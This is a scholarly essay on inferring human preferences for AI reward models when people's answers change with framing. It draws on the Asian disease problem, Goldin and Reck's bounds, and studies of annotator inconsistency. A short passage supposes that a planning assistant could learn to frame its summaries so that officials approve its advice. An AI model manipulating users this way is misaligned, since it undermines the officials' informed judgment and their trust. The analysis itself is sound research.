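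An argument for consistency can make the problem worse. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of someone who chose programme A in the first scenario, and conclude that this person should choose it in the second too. But someone who took the sure option first and the gamble second can become consistent by changing either answer. A neutral argument would also include the possibility that the second answer is the better one.

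### A procedure for collecting considered answers

A developer could combine these methods as follows.

1. Randomly choose a frame for each person and ask the completed disease problem in that frame. After several unrelated questions, ask it in the other frame. Both times, offer "no preference" as well as the two programmes.
2. Show both versions side by side, with a table of how many of the 600 people live and die under each possible result. Ask a simple question to check that the person understands the equivalence. Report the answers of people who fail it separately instead of discarding them.
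3. Before giving any arguments, ask whether people should answer the two versions alike, and whether it would be reasonable not to.
4. Give one argument for matching answers and one for allowing them to differ, of similar length and in random order. Then repeat the questions from step 3.
5. Let everyone revise, including people whose answers already match, without preselecting an option. Ask for a short reason. Ask anyone who still has no preference whether one extra survivor would decide it.
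6. Repeat the exercise a few weeks later with different numbers, starting with the frame that the person saw second the first time.

| Outcome | What it counts as |
|---|---|
| Most people settle on the same option, whichever frame they saw first | Evidence that they prefer this option on reflection, and that those who revised towards it had made an error by their own standards |
| People's answers match, but the option they settle on depends on which frame they saw first | Evidence that they want to be consistent, but not of which option they prefer |
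| A person keeps different answers because one programme seems to have different consequences | A sign that the question is unclear, so the developer should rewrite it and ask again |
| A person keeps different answers and considers either programme acceptable | Evidence that the person does not rank the programmes, not that the person values the wording |
| A person keeps different answers but thinks they should match | An unresolved conflict, which may reflect fatigue, so neither answer should count as considered |
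| A person has no preference, and one extra survivor would decide it | A tie |
| A person has no preference, and one extra survivor would not decide it | Evidence of incomplete preferences |

The first two outcomes are visible only in the data for the whole group. A single annotator starts with only one frame, so her record looks the same whether she reconsidered or repeated herself. So the developer should keep everyone's original answers and the order of the frames, even after people revise their answers.

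## Inferring preferences from answers given under different wordings

Most preference data come from people who answered a question once, in one frame, and never reconsidered, so a developer has to infer what those people want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that an algorithm cannot learn people's values and biases together without further assumptions, however many of their choices it observes.

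### Many values fit the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof divides a person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function records how much the person values each outcome. The planner turns those values into actions, and it includes the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, which makes the observer's task as easy as possible.

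Observed actions alone cannot rule out any set of values. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. Whatever a system does with only this evidence, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

The disease problem shows how this happens. Suppose again that the number saved by the sure option varies while the gamble stays the same. In the gain frame, one annotator takes the sure option whenever it saves more than 175 people, but in the loss frame she takes it only when it saves more than 225. These switching points are close to those prospect theory predicts. At least five explanations fit all her answers, and they lead to different advice.

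| What she values | What distorts her choices | Advice if the sure option saves 190 | Advice if it saves 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the expected number of survivors | The gain frame makes the sure option look 25 lives better, and the loss frame makes it look 25 lives worse | Gamble | Sure option |
| Survivors and the wording, which is worth 25 lives for or against the sure option | Nothing | Sure option in the gain frame, gamble in the loss frame | Sure option in the gain frame, gamble in the loss frame |
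| Survivors and certainty, which is worth 25 lives | The loss frame makes the sure option look 50 lives worse | Sure option | Sure option |
| Survivors and a chance of saving everyone, which is worth 25 lives | The gain frame makes the sure option look 50 lives better | Gamble | Gamble |
| As few survivors as possible | The same 25-life distortions, and she always picks the option she values less | Sure option | Gamble |

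A biased person who cares only about survivors and an unbiased person who cares about the wording make the same choice at every number and in both frames, so more answers of this kind could not tell them apart. Both explanations include the same figure of 25 lives, as an error in the first and a value in the second.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that would help. They measured the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd explanations turned out to be among the simplest:

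- the person values nothing and acts by rote;
- the person values doing exactly what she does in each situation, and is perfectly rational;
- the person values doing anything else, and is perfectly irrational.

A programmer who has a complete description of someone's behaviour can build any of these explanations with a few more lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter, since each has to reproduce the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation has a one-character name.

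Every explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the values are reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of what the person wants. For an annotator who cares only about survivors, the counterpart is one who wants as few survivors as possible but plans against her own wishes. Searching for the simplest explanation would therefore not even establish that she wants people to live.

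Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. They call such premises normative assumptions. Developers who ask annotators to reconsider their answers still need these assumptions, because a considered answer is one more piece of behaviour, and trusting it over a first reaction is itself a normative assumption.

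People routinely infer what others want, and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. A developer can use such assumptions too, but has to choose them and should state them.

### Building the bias into the model

One way to supply the missing assumptions is to specify the biases people might have. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate rewards so much weight that people abandon their own plans. In their model, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures how impatient the person is.

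Evans and colleagues applied their model to a simulated person who walks through a small town to find lunch. In three episodes, the person ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A standard model, which treats departures from rational choice as random noise, infers a preference for doughnuts. But in the café episode, the person took a longer route that avoided the doughnut shop, as someone might if they wanted to eat at the café but expected the doughnuts to tempt them. Evans and colleagues' model, which accounts for preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise together, gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points.

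This conclusion depends on what the model's designers assumed in advance about which biases are possible, their mathematical form and how likely each is. Assuming that high levels of noise are less likely raises the 59%. The designers also assumed that the value of a meal before discounting is what the person really wants. The economist Bernheim questions that assumption in his own field. Someone could equally hold that happiness comes from living in the moment, and that people think too much when they plan ahead. Comparing the model with human judges doesn't settle this, because the judges may share the designers' assumption.

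Evans and colleagues mention framing effects as another systematic bias but do not model them. A developer could add them to the model with three unknown quantities, all measured in lives: the value of certainty (c), the distortion in the gain frame (g) and the distortion in the loss frame (l). The annotator takes the sure option, which saves N people, when N + c + g is more than 200 in the gain frame, and when N + c + l is more than 200 in the loss frame. Her switching points of 175 and 225 give two equations:

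- c + g = 25
- c + l = −25

Two equations cannot determine three unknowns. If the developer assumes that the frames distort the respondent's choices equally in opposite directions, certainty is worth nothing to her. If the developer assumes that the gain frame causes no distortion (g = 0), certainty is worth 25 lives. If the developer assumes instead that the loss frame causes none (l = 0), certainty is worth minus 25 lives, so the respondent would give up 25 lives to keep the chance of saving everyone. A statistical program would still produce an estimate of c, but the estimate would depend on the developer's assumptions about g and l.

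### Ranking only what people never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank one option above another only if a person never chooses the second when the first is available. This rule avoids the need to decide which answers are distorted. They show that it never overrules a person's choices, and that no other rule with this property can rank more options.

When the sure option saves more than 225 people, the annotator chooses it in both frames, so the rule ranks it above the gamble. When it saves fewer than 175, the rule ranks the gamble higher. Between those numbers, her choice depends on the frame, so the rule does not rank the options. The original disease problem is in this range, since its sure option saves 200 people.

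The rule still provides some information. Bernheim gives the example of someone who would accept between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on the frame. An economist can then say that the object is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to that person. In the same way, the gamble is worth between 175 and 225 certain survivors to the annotator. The rule thus assigns her the kind of incomplete ranking that McKenzie and colleagues think many people have.

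Trying more wordings can only remove rankings, because each new wording is another chance for someone to reverse a choice. A developer who gave equal weight to every wording, including the incomplete ones in DeKay's experiment, might be able to rank almost nothing.

The rule also requires each person's choices in both frames, but each person in the 1981 experiment saw only one. Goldin and Reck (2018) point out in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* that researchers usually observe each person in only one frame, and that the rule provides no information about people whose choices change with the frame.

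### Estimating what consistent choosers prefer

Goldin and Reck developed a method for data in which each person answers only once. It defines types of people by what they would choose in each frame, although nobody can observe a particular person's type. Y1 is the share who choose the sure option in the gain frame, and Y0 is the share who choose it in the loss frame.

| | Would take the sure option in the loss frame | Would gamble in the loss frame |
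|---|---|---|
| Would take the sure option in the gain frame | Consistent choosers of the sure option: Y0 | People who follow the frame: Y1 − Y0 |
| Would gamble in the gain frame | People who react against the frame: assumed to be zero | Consistent choosers of the gamble: 1 − Y1 |

These shares depend on four assumptions, which Goldin and Reck state for choices in general. For the disease problem they are as follows.

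1. **Frame separability.** A person's preference between the programmes doesn't depend on the wording.
2. **Frame exogeneity.** The frame that people see is unrelated to how they would choose. Assigning frames at random ensures this.
3. **The consistency principle.** If someone would choose the same option in both frames, that person prefers it.
4. **Frame monotonicity.** The frame moves everyone it affects in the same direction. Here, nobody would gamble in the gain frame and take the sure option in the loss frame.

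The people who resist the frame reveal the most. Someone who takes the sure option in the loss frame would, by the fourth assumption, also take it in the gain frame. The share Y0 therefore consists entirely of consistent choosers of the sure option. By the same reasoning, everyone who gambles in the gain frame is a consistent chooser of the gamble, and their share is 1 − Y1. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so a researcher can add the shares together. Consistent choosers make up Y0 + 1 − Y1 of the population, and the proportion of them who prefer the sure option is

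Y0 / (Y0 + 1 − Y1).

The remaining Y1 − Y0 choose according to the frame, so their choices do not reveal what they prefer. The share of the whole population that prefers the sure option must therefore lie between Y0, if all of them prefer the gamble, and Y1, if all of them prefer the sure option.

The table applies the method to the 1981 data and to McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, in which the same people answered in both frames.

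| | Tversky and Kahneman | McKenzie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the sure option in the gain frame (Y1) | 72% | 71% |
| Chose the sure option in the loss frame (Y0) | 22% | 55% |
| Consistent choosers | 22 + 28 = 50% | 55 + 29 = 84% |
| Share of consistent choosers who prefer the sure option | 22/50 = 44% | 55/84 = 65% |
| Possible share of everyone who prefers it | 22% to 72% | 55% to 71% |
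| Average of the two frames | 47% | 63% |

In the 1981 data, the preferences of half the population are unknown. Most consistent choosers seem to prefer the gamble, but with about 150 people in each frame, the estimate that 44% of them prefer the sure option has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. A developer cannot tell from these data which option most people want. In McKenzie and colleagues' data, the lower bound on the share of people who prefer the sure option is above one half. If the assumptions hold, and leaving sampling error aside, a majority prefers the sure option whatever the people who follow the frame want.

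Describing the options completely can narrow the bounds on the share of people who prefer the sure option. With the standard descriptions in DeKay's experiment, 76% chose it in the gain frame and 53% in the loss frame, so the bounds are about 24 percentage points apart. With complete descriptions, the figures were 75% and 65%, which reduces the gap to about 10 points. With these descriptions, about 72% of those who choose the same option in both frames prefer the sure one.

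The third assumption can fail even when answers agree, because a person may make the same mistake in both frames. Goldin and Reck give the example of an employee who declines a pension plan, whichever option is the default, only because of a bias towards spending now. In the disease problem, someone might wrongly calculate that the gamble saves 100 people on average, and so choose the sure option in both frames. The formula counts this mistaken choice as a preference for the sure option.

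### People who react against the frame

Some people, whom Goldin and Reck call frame-defiers, might move in the opposite direction to everyone else. For example, someone who suspects that the word "saved" was chosen to promote the sure option might gamble in the gain frame and take the sure option in the loss frame.

A frame-defier takes the sure option under the loss frame and the gamble under the gain frame, and in either case looks like a consistent chooser of that option. Random assignment divides the defiers about equally between the frames, so they add the same amount to both groups of apparent consistent choosers and pull the estimate towards one half. To correct for a share D of defiers, a researcher subtracts D from both Y0 and 1 − Y1. The bounds for the whole population also widen by D on each side.

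| Defiers | 1981 data: consistent choosers who prefer the sure option | 1981 data: possible share of everyone | McKenzie and colleagues: consistent choosers who prefer the sure option | McKenzie and colleagues: possible share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 22% to 72% | 65% | 55% to 71% |
| 5% | 43% | 17% to 77% | 68% | 50% to 76% |
| 10% | 40% | 12% to 82% | 70% | 45% to 81% |
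| As many as the data allow | 0% | 0% to 94% | 100% | 26% to 100% |

The data allow at most 22% defiers in the 1981 experiment and 29% in the later one. Without a limit on their number, we can infer almost nothing about preferences from the 1981 answers. Most of McKenzie and colleagues' participants could prefer the gamble, even though a majority chose the sure option in each frame.

Those extremes are unlikely, but there may well be a few defiers, people who gamble in the gain frame and take the sure option in the loss frame. If some people answer each version by mentally tossing a coin, about a quarter of them will be defiers by chance.

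When people answer in both frames, a researcher can count the defiers, who switch in the opposite direction from most switchers. About 20% of McKenzie and colleagues' participants individually showed the framing effect, but the totals for the two frames differ by only 16 points. If all of the 20% switched in the usual direction, about 4% must have switched the other way. Consistent choosers then make up 76% of participants, and 67% of them prefer the sure option. These figures are close to the 84% and 65% estimated by assuming there are no defiers, so the correction is small here. But people who answer twice may repeat their first answer, so such data can overstate how many are consistent.

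With only one answer per person, a researcher can still look for groups in which the framing effect is reversed. Goldin and Reck checked this for employees of different ages, incomes, races and sexes in their pension data, and the default moved every group in the expected direction. Such a check can show that the fourth assumption fails but cannot prove that it holds, because a group can move in the expected direction on average even if some members move the other way.

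### Why averaging pulls the result towards one half

When equal numbers of people see each frame, half of those who follow the frame choose the sure option. Averaging over the frames therefore mixes consistent choosers' preferences with an artificial fifty-fifty split among everyone else.

- In the 1981 data, the average is 50% × 44% + 50% × 50% = 47%.
- In McKenzie and colleagues' data, it is 84% × 65.5% + 16% × 50% = 63%.

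For the 1981 data, averaging halves the distance from an even split. A reward model fitted to the average would score the sure option 0.12 below the gamble, compared with 0.24 below if it were fitted only to the consistent choosers.

The averaged answer still favours the same option, so the difference may not matter to a system that only recommends whichever programme scores higher. It matters when a decision needs more than a simple majority. Goldin and Reck give the example of a referendum in which support depends on the wording of the question. Suppose that 60% of voters are consistent and that three quarters of them support the proposal. If half of the ballot papers use each wording, the proposal gets 60% × 75% + 40% × 50% = 65% of the vote, and it fails if it needs two thirds. Goldin and Reck suggest that the choices of consistent voters may be the best guide in such cases.

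If the frames are not equally common, the estimate is pulled towards the share of answers that came from the gain frame rather than one half.

### What the other people might prefer

A developer who discards answers that change with the wording assumes either that the people who gave them have no preference that matters or that their preferences resemble everyone else's. Goldin and Reck accept that the first view is possible, and anyone who holds it needs only the preferences of consistent choosers. The second view can be partly tested, and it was probably wrong in Goldin and Reck's pension data.

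At the company Goldin and Reck studied, 49% of new employees joined the pension plan when they had to sign up, and 86% when the company enrolled them automatically. By the formula, 63% were consistent, and 78% of those preferred to join. But better-paid employees were both more consistent and keener to join, which suggests that the inconsistent employees were less keen. When Goldin and Reck assumed that consistent and inconsistent employees of the same pay, age, race and sex had the same preferences, they estimated that 71% of the inconsistent employees preferred to join. When they instead assumed that people override the default only if enough is at stake for them, the estimate from the same data fell to 56%.

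A similar connection could exist in the disease problem. People who feel strongly about guaranteeing some survivors may be less swayed by the wording, so consistent choosers might be more cautious than the rest. A developer could compare people with similar numeracy or similar views about risk, but they may still differ in other ways.

Goldin and Reck also propose using a decision quality instrument, which is anything that makes people more or less consistent without changing what they prefer, such as time pressure or having to memorise a ten-digit number. A researcher can compare answers given with and without it to estimate the preferences of the people who are consistent in only one of the two conditions.

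Complete descriptions might serve this purpose. In DeKay's data, they raise the estimated share of people who choose consistently from 76.3% to 90.1% (13.8 percentage points) and the share who consistently choose the sure option from 52.5% to 65.1% (12.6 points). This implies that about 91% (12.6/13.8) of the people who became consistent prefer the sure option. The figure is only a rough illustration, since it is a ratio of two small differences and combines all four of DeKay's problems. It also holds only if completing a description makes nobody less consistent and changes nobody's preference, which may be false if some people had read "200" as "at least 200".

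### The assumption that the wording is irrelevant

All of these calculations assume frame separability, which means that wording does not affect which programme a person prefers. Defenders and critics of framing effects disagree about this assumption. Goldin and Reck state that it determines what counts as a frame. If someone chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, the season is not a frame, because it affects what the person wants.

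The same applies to an annotator who values the wording itself. She prefers the sure option when the text says "saved" and the gamble when it says "die". Both answers are correct, but the method would classify her as following the frame and treat her preference as unknown. The formula gives 44% for the 1981 data whether or not wording matters to people, so that result cannot support the formula's underlying assumption.

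Researchers can test whether a frame conveys information, such as whether employees treat a default pension contribution as advice from their employer. Goldin and Reck doubt that they do, because employees whom the company had not enrolled automatically did not move their contributions towards the default rate. A developer could run similar tests for hints in the words "saved" and "die". But these tests cannot establish whether the wording should count when it conveys nothing new.

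Bernheim offers a practical reason for leaving the wording out of people's preferences. An economist who studies choices to advise a planner needs those choices to be about things the planner can provide. If people also care about the circumstances in which they choose, the economist can learn little from their choices about what the planner should do, because the planner will be choosing in different circumstances. This argument fits the disease problem well, since the 600 people will receive a programme whichever description the official read. It is a good reason to treat complete and accurate descriptions as frames, but it depends on the purpose of the advice, and no one could have inferred it from the annotators' answers.

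### Whether there is a preference to recover

Goldin and Reck also assume that everyone has a preference between the two options, even people whose choices change. Economists who evaluate policies often assume the same. They treat choices that vary with irrelevant circumstances as mistakes, and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to reason and perfect self-control. Critics call this preference purification. The CPT debiasing that Thoma criticises is one form of it.

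The economist Robert Sugden (2021) argues that most work of this kind relies on the idea of an "inner rational agent" that has no basis in psychology. In this view, people have consistent preferences beneath their biases, and economists only have to remove the biases. In earlier work with two colleagues, Sugden pointed out that psychologists have to explain consistent choices as much as inconsistent ones. Nobody has described a mental process that would give the inner agent a complete set of preferences unaffected by context.

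Their example is a customer in a cafeteria who takes cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. They imagine giving him perfect memory, intelligence and self-control. He would then know everything relevant about cake and fruit, but he might still have no decisive reason to think either was better for him. If so, he would break no rule of good reasoning by taking whichever was displayed more prominently.

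An annotator who made no errors of reasoning would see that "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same result. She could not consistently believe that the sure option is better under one description and worse under the other. But if her values did not rank the programmes, she could still follow whichever inclination the wording produced, and the framing effect would remain. The upper and lower bounds for the 1981 data would then not enclose any true share, because some respondents would have no preference to count.

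Bernheim agrees that economists should not presuppose "true preferences". He thinks that people weigh the many things they care about against each other only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and that the weights may depend on the context. So even a well-informed judgment can change with the frame. But he thinks economists can identify mistakes without knowing what a person truly prefers, so they don't have to accept every choice at face value.

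For Bernheim to call a choice a mistake, the person must have misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information available, and must choose differently when the misunderstanding is absent. One example is an American in London who looks left and steps in front of a bus. He didn't notice the traffic, and he waits at the kerb when he does notice it, so an observer can call the step a mistake without a theory of his deeper preferences. Inconsistent choices alone aren't enough to show a mistake. Bernheim criticises a well-known study of shoppers who bought less when price labels included sales tax. The researchers treated the choices made without such labels as errors, although their own survey had found that shoppers knew about the tax. The labels might instead have changed what people were thinking about.

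For the disease problem, a developer could follow this approach by asking each annotator how many of the 600 people die under the sure option. If an annotator gives the wrong number and chooses differently after seeing a table of the outcomes, the developer has grounds for excluding the first choice. If an annotator understands both descriptions and still chooses differently under each, both answers count, and Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves the programmes unranked.

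Bernheim's approach does not rely on an inner rational agent, but it also does not promise a definite answer for everyone. It fits the disease problem less well than the cases he designed it for. He defers to people's choices because they know their own experience best and choose to benefit themselves. An annotator choosing between the two programmes is deciding for 600 strangers, and has no private knowledge of what would be good for them. Her answer may still deserve weight as a moral judgment or a vote on public policy, but a developer who uses it as a training target needs a different argument for deferring to it.

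## Choosing what the system should learn

Suppose a health department wants an AI assistant to help officials plan for epidemics. An official describes an outbreak like the one in the disease problem, with 600 lives at risk, and asks whether to choose the sure option or the gamble. The developer has collected people's answers to this question in both frames and must decide which of the assistant's replies to reward.

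The assistant could reproduce the answer people give in the official's frame, average the answers over both frames, follow the consistent choosers, apply a corrected rule, or report the disagreement and ask the official. The table shows the result of each target with the 1981 answers and with DeKay's answers to complete descriptions. Percentages are the shares of people who favour the option shown.

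| Training target | 1981 answers | DeKay's complete descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce each frame's answer | Sure option in the gain frame (72%), gamble in the loss frame (78%) | Sure option in both frames (75% and 65%) |
| Average the frames | Gamble (53%) | Sure option (70%) |
| Follow consistent choosers | Gamble (56%) | Sure option (72%) |
| Correct by counting expected survivors | Tie | Tie |
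| Report the disagreement and ask | The official decides | The official decides, knowing that most people took the sure option in either frame |

With DeKay's answers, every target that follows people's choices leads to the sure option. A developer may therefore gain more from improving the question than from choosing carefully among these targets. But the targets might lead to different options in a less cautious group.

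### Reproducing or averaging the answers

Reproducing the pattern is the right target if the department wants predictions. An assistant that helps write public announcements should predict that people will like the sure option more when the outcomes are described as lives saved. Using the same target for advice would mean treating an official's choice of words as a good reason to change the recommendation, so two officials who disagree could each get the assistant's support by rewording the request.

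*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a system rewarded differently in different contexts may also try to influence the context. It might, for example, persuade users to give it instructions that are easier to satisfy. The planning assistant writes summaries as well as recommendations, so it could learn to describe the programmes in whichever frame makes officials more likely to approve of its advice.

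Averaging avoids conflicting advice and uses everyone's answers. The developer attaches the same pooled result to both wordings of the question. This assumes that both frames deserve equal weight and that the two wordings fairly represent all the ways of asking. DeKay's data cast doubt on the second assumption, because the average can depend heavily on what the descriptions leave out. Averaging the two frames gives the sure option 70% support with complete descriptions, 64% with the standard ones and 53% with the "enlarged" pair, which contrasts the best part of one option with the worst part of the other.

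Averaging can also turn a near tie into firm advice. In the 1981 data, 53% chose the gamble, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. An official told only to take the gamble would not know that the respondents were almost evenly divided.

### Following people who answer consistently

A developer might prefer to learn only from people whose answers don't depend on the frame. The estimate for consistent choosers allows this, provided that everyone else's preferences either don't count or are similar. Evidence from real training data casts doubt on whether they are similar.

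Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median annotator's own rate of inconsistency | 56% | 37% |

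In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs repeated the same prompt and reply exactly, so a change of wording could not explain the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these into their four types of response and proposed a way to handle each type.

| Type | Share of the 44 | Example | Proposed handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No underlying preference | 57% | One person gave a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 points | Exclude or give less weight |
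| Preference constructed on the spot | 32% | A neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Faulty measurement | 9% | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | Fix the question or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 2% | A reply agreeing with a political judgment got 63 and 85 | Use for training, while allowing for differences between people |

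These shares cover only ratings already found to be inconsistent, so genuine preferences may be much more common in the data as a whole.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording in PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. The researchers judged three pairs of prompts to be equivalent in meaning. In 17% of the 281 comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and rapidly increase reactivity while ignoring alarms. The same annotator gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

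Ghafouri and colleagues regard the two requests as identical dangerous content, but the requests are less clearly equivalent than the two frames of the completed disease problem. Someone who doesn't know what suppressing a shutdown can do might take maximising power for an ordinary engineering goal. The developer of the planning assistant would have to rule out such misunderstandings before attributing a difference to wording alone.

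The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators therefore raised the average ratings, and it also reversed 18.6% of the majority verdicts. Some of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, the filter removed noise but also changed whose standards the labels represented.

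Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators, or giving them less weight, improves the reward model, let alone a model trained with it. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological information hardly helped predict who would be inconsistent, so a developer can't easily avoid the problem by choosing which annotators to recruit.

A system that followed only the consistent choosers in the 1981 answers would ignore about half the respondents on a question of public policy. Those respondents' answers probably belong to the constructed type, which Ghafouri and colleagues would not exclude. Excluding an annotator is easier to defend if they also misunderstand the numbers or rate identical trivial items very differently.

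### Correcting health valuations with a formula

A developer can also model how people's answers become distorted and remove the distortion, instead of choosing whose answers to follow. Health economists have worked on such corrections for more than two decades. To compare treatments, they value each state of health on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). In one method, an interviewer asks people to imagine living with a chronic condition and offers them a gamble that would either restore full health or kill them. The interviewer looks for the probability p of full health at which they find the gamble exactly as good as keeping the condition. If people maximise expected utility, p is the value of the condition.

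Another method fixes the probability and asks which certain outcome is as good as the gamble. The two methods should give the same values, but the first usually gives higher ones. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, proposed corrections for both methods based on prospect theory. In the first method, the chronic condition is the reference point. If u is its value, the gamble offers a gain of 1 − u and risks a loss of u. The person is indifferent when the two balance:

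w⁺(p) × (1 − u) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights people give to the probabilities of gains and losses, and λ is the loss-aversion factor. Solving for u gives the corrected value:

u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p))

Suppose someone is indifferent when the chance of full health is 85%. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, w⁺(0.85) is about 0.65, w⁻(0.15) is about 0.22 and λ is 2.25. The corrected value is 0.65 / (0.65 + 2.25 × 0.22), or about 0.57, instead of 0.85. Correcting only for loss aversion would give 0.72. The full correction raises the benefit of a cure from 0.15 to 0.43 for each year of life, which could change the treatments a health service pays for.

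In Bleichrodt and colleagues' experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancy between the two methods. Later tests partly support the approach. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) compared five methods of measuring utility, using answers from 65 economics students. Prospect theory made the answers more consistent than expected utility theory did when one of the options was certain, but not when both were risky.

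In *QALYs without bias?* (2019), Lipman, Brouwer and Attema measured people's loss aversion, probability weighting and valuation of additional years of life. After they corrected for all three, the results of the gamble method no longer differed significantly from those of a method that asks how many years people would give up for full health.

Two methods can agree because both are wrong in the same way, so people's own revisions are a more direct check on whether the corrected values are what people want. In *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022) interviewed 150 members of the Dutch public and let them adjust their valuations. The correction formula generally lowered the values, and the respondents' own adjustments went in the same direction.

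### Applying the correction to the epidemic

In the model that Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker used, value depends on final outcomes, so 200 survivors are worth the same in either frame. Call this value v, on a scale where no survivors count as 0 and 600 as 1. With the 1992 estimates, a person takes the sure option in the gain frame if v is above w⁺(1/3), about 0.336, and in the loss frame if v is above 1 − w⁻(2/3), about 0.436. The loss-aversion factor cancels out again.

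Someone who shows the usual framing effect must therefore have a v between 0.336 and 0.436. Once the developer replaces the distorted probabilities with the real ones, the threshold is 1/3 in both frames. Everyone in that range should then take the sure option, so the assistant recommends it.

Other corrections give different results. In prospect theory's usual form, the value curve bends around the reference point, so a developer can't recover a single value for 200 survivors. Counting only expected survivors makes the sure option and the gamble tie, while the people who chose consistently in 1981 favoured the gamble. The corrected rule gives the same advice in both frames, but that advice depends on the model used for the correction.

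A developer could test the model as the health economists did, by measuring the same preference in two ways. The developer would ask some people how many certain survivors are as good as a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and ask others what chance of saving all 600 is as good as saving 200 for certain. If the correction made the two results agree, the developer would have more reason to use it, though no proof that the corrected value was right.

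### Correcting judgments about who gets a kidney

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose a broader correction for moral judgments. They describe a surgeon woken at 3 a.m. who has minutes to decide which patient should receive a kidney and no time to read the patients' charts. An AI system trained on the surgeon's earlier judgments could predict what the surgeon would say if free of ignorance, confusion and bias.

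To build it, researchers first ask people which features of patients should and should not affect the decision. Most people accept urgency and the likelihood of success, for example, but reject race and wealth. The researchers then construct cases in which the relevant features conflict, ask who should get the kidney, and use machine learning to model each person's judgments. People can also choose to flip a coin, which helps show when they see no important difference between patients.

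To correct for ignorance, researchers give people different amounts of information and measure how their answers change. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest handling framing in a similar way, by learning how wording affects judgments and then predicting what people would say if they had seen both frames. The surgeon would still make the decision, but would have a reason to think again or consult colleagues if the system disagreed.

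The developer of the planning assistant would ask people whether certainty, the number of survivors and the wording should affect the choice, then collect answers from people who had seen both frames. This correction relies on people's own standards, so it is easier to justify than one the developer chose. But experiments by Frisch and by McKenzie and colleagues showed that seeing both frames doesn't always settle which judgment the system should learn.

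Interviews about kidney allocation give another reason for caution. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public. Four participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgments. Two of the cases came from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers, so judgments might be more stable in easier cases.

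The interviews also showed how a simple model can misrepresent stable judgments. Half of the participants applied thresholds or otherwise gave a feature more weight at some levels than at others. For instance, some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. An annotator in the epidemic case might care a great deal about saving at least one person and less about each additional survivor. A model that gave every survivor the same weight would treat this concern as an error.

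Keswani and colleagues conclude that AI models of moral decisions wrongly assume stable preferences and often use formulas too simple to capture how people reason. Most participants did not reject AI altogether. Thirteen thought it could be useful, and 17 wanted cautious use with substantial human oversight. The participants' views are compatible with Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's plan for a system that advises the surgeon, but give little support to one that acts on its corrected prediction alone.

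### Reporting the disagreement and asking

When people's preferences don't settle which programme to choose, the developer can instead reward a reply that leaves the choice open. The assistant would describe both programmes fully, mention that people's choices shift with the wording, and ask whether guaranteeing some survivors matters more than keeping a chance to save everyone.

This target assumes that an official is available, has the authority to choose and can understand the explanation. It doesn't require the developer to decide whose answers are errors. A reward model can also learn this target. It can't represent the programmes themselves as unranked, but it can give its highest score to a reply that explains both and asks the official to choose.

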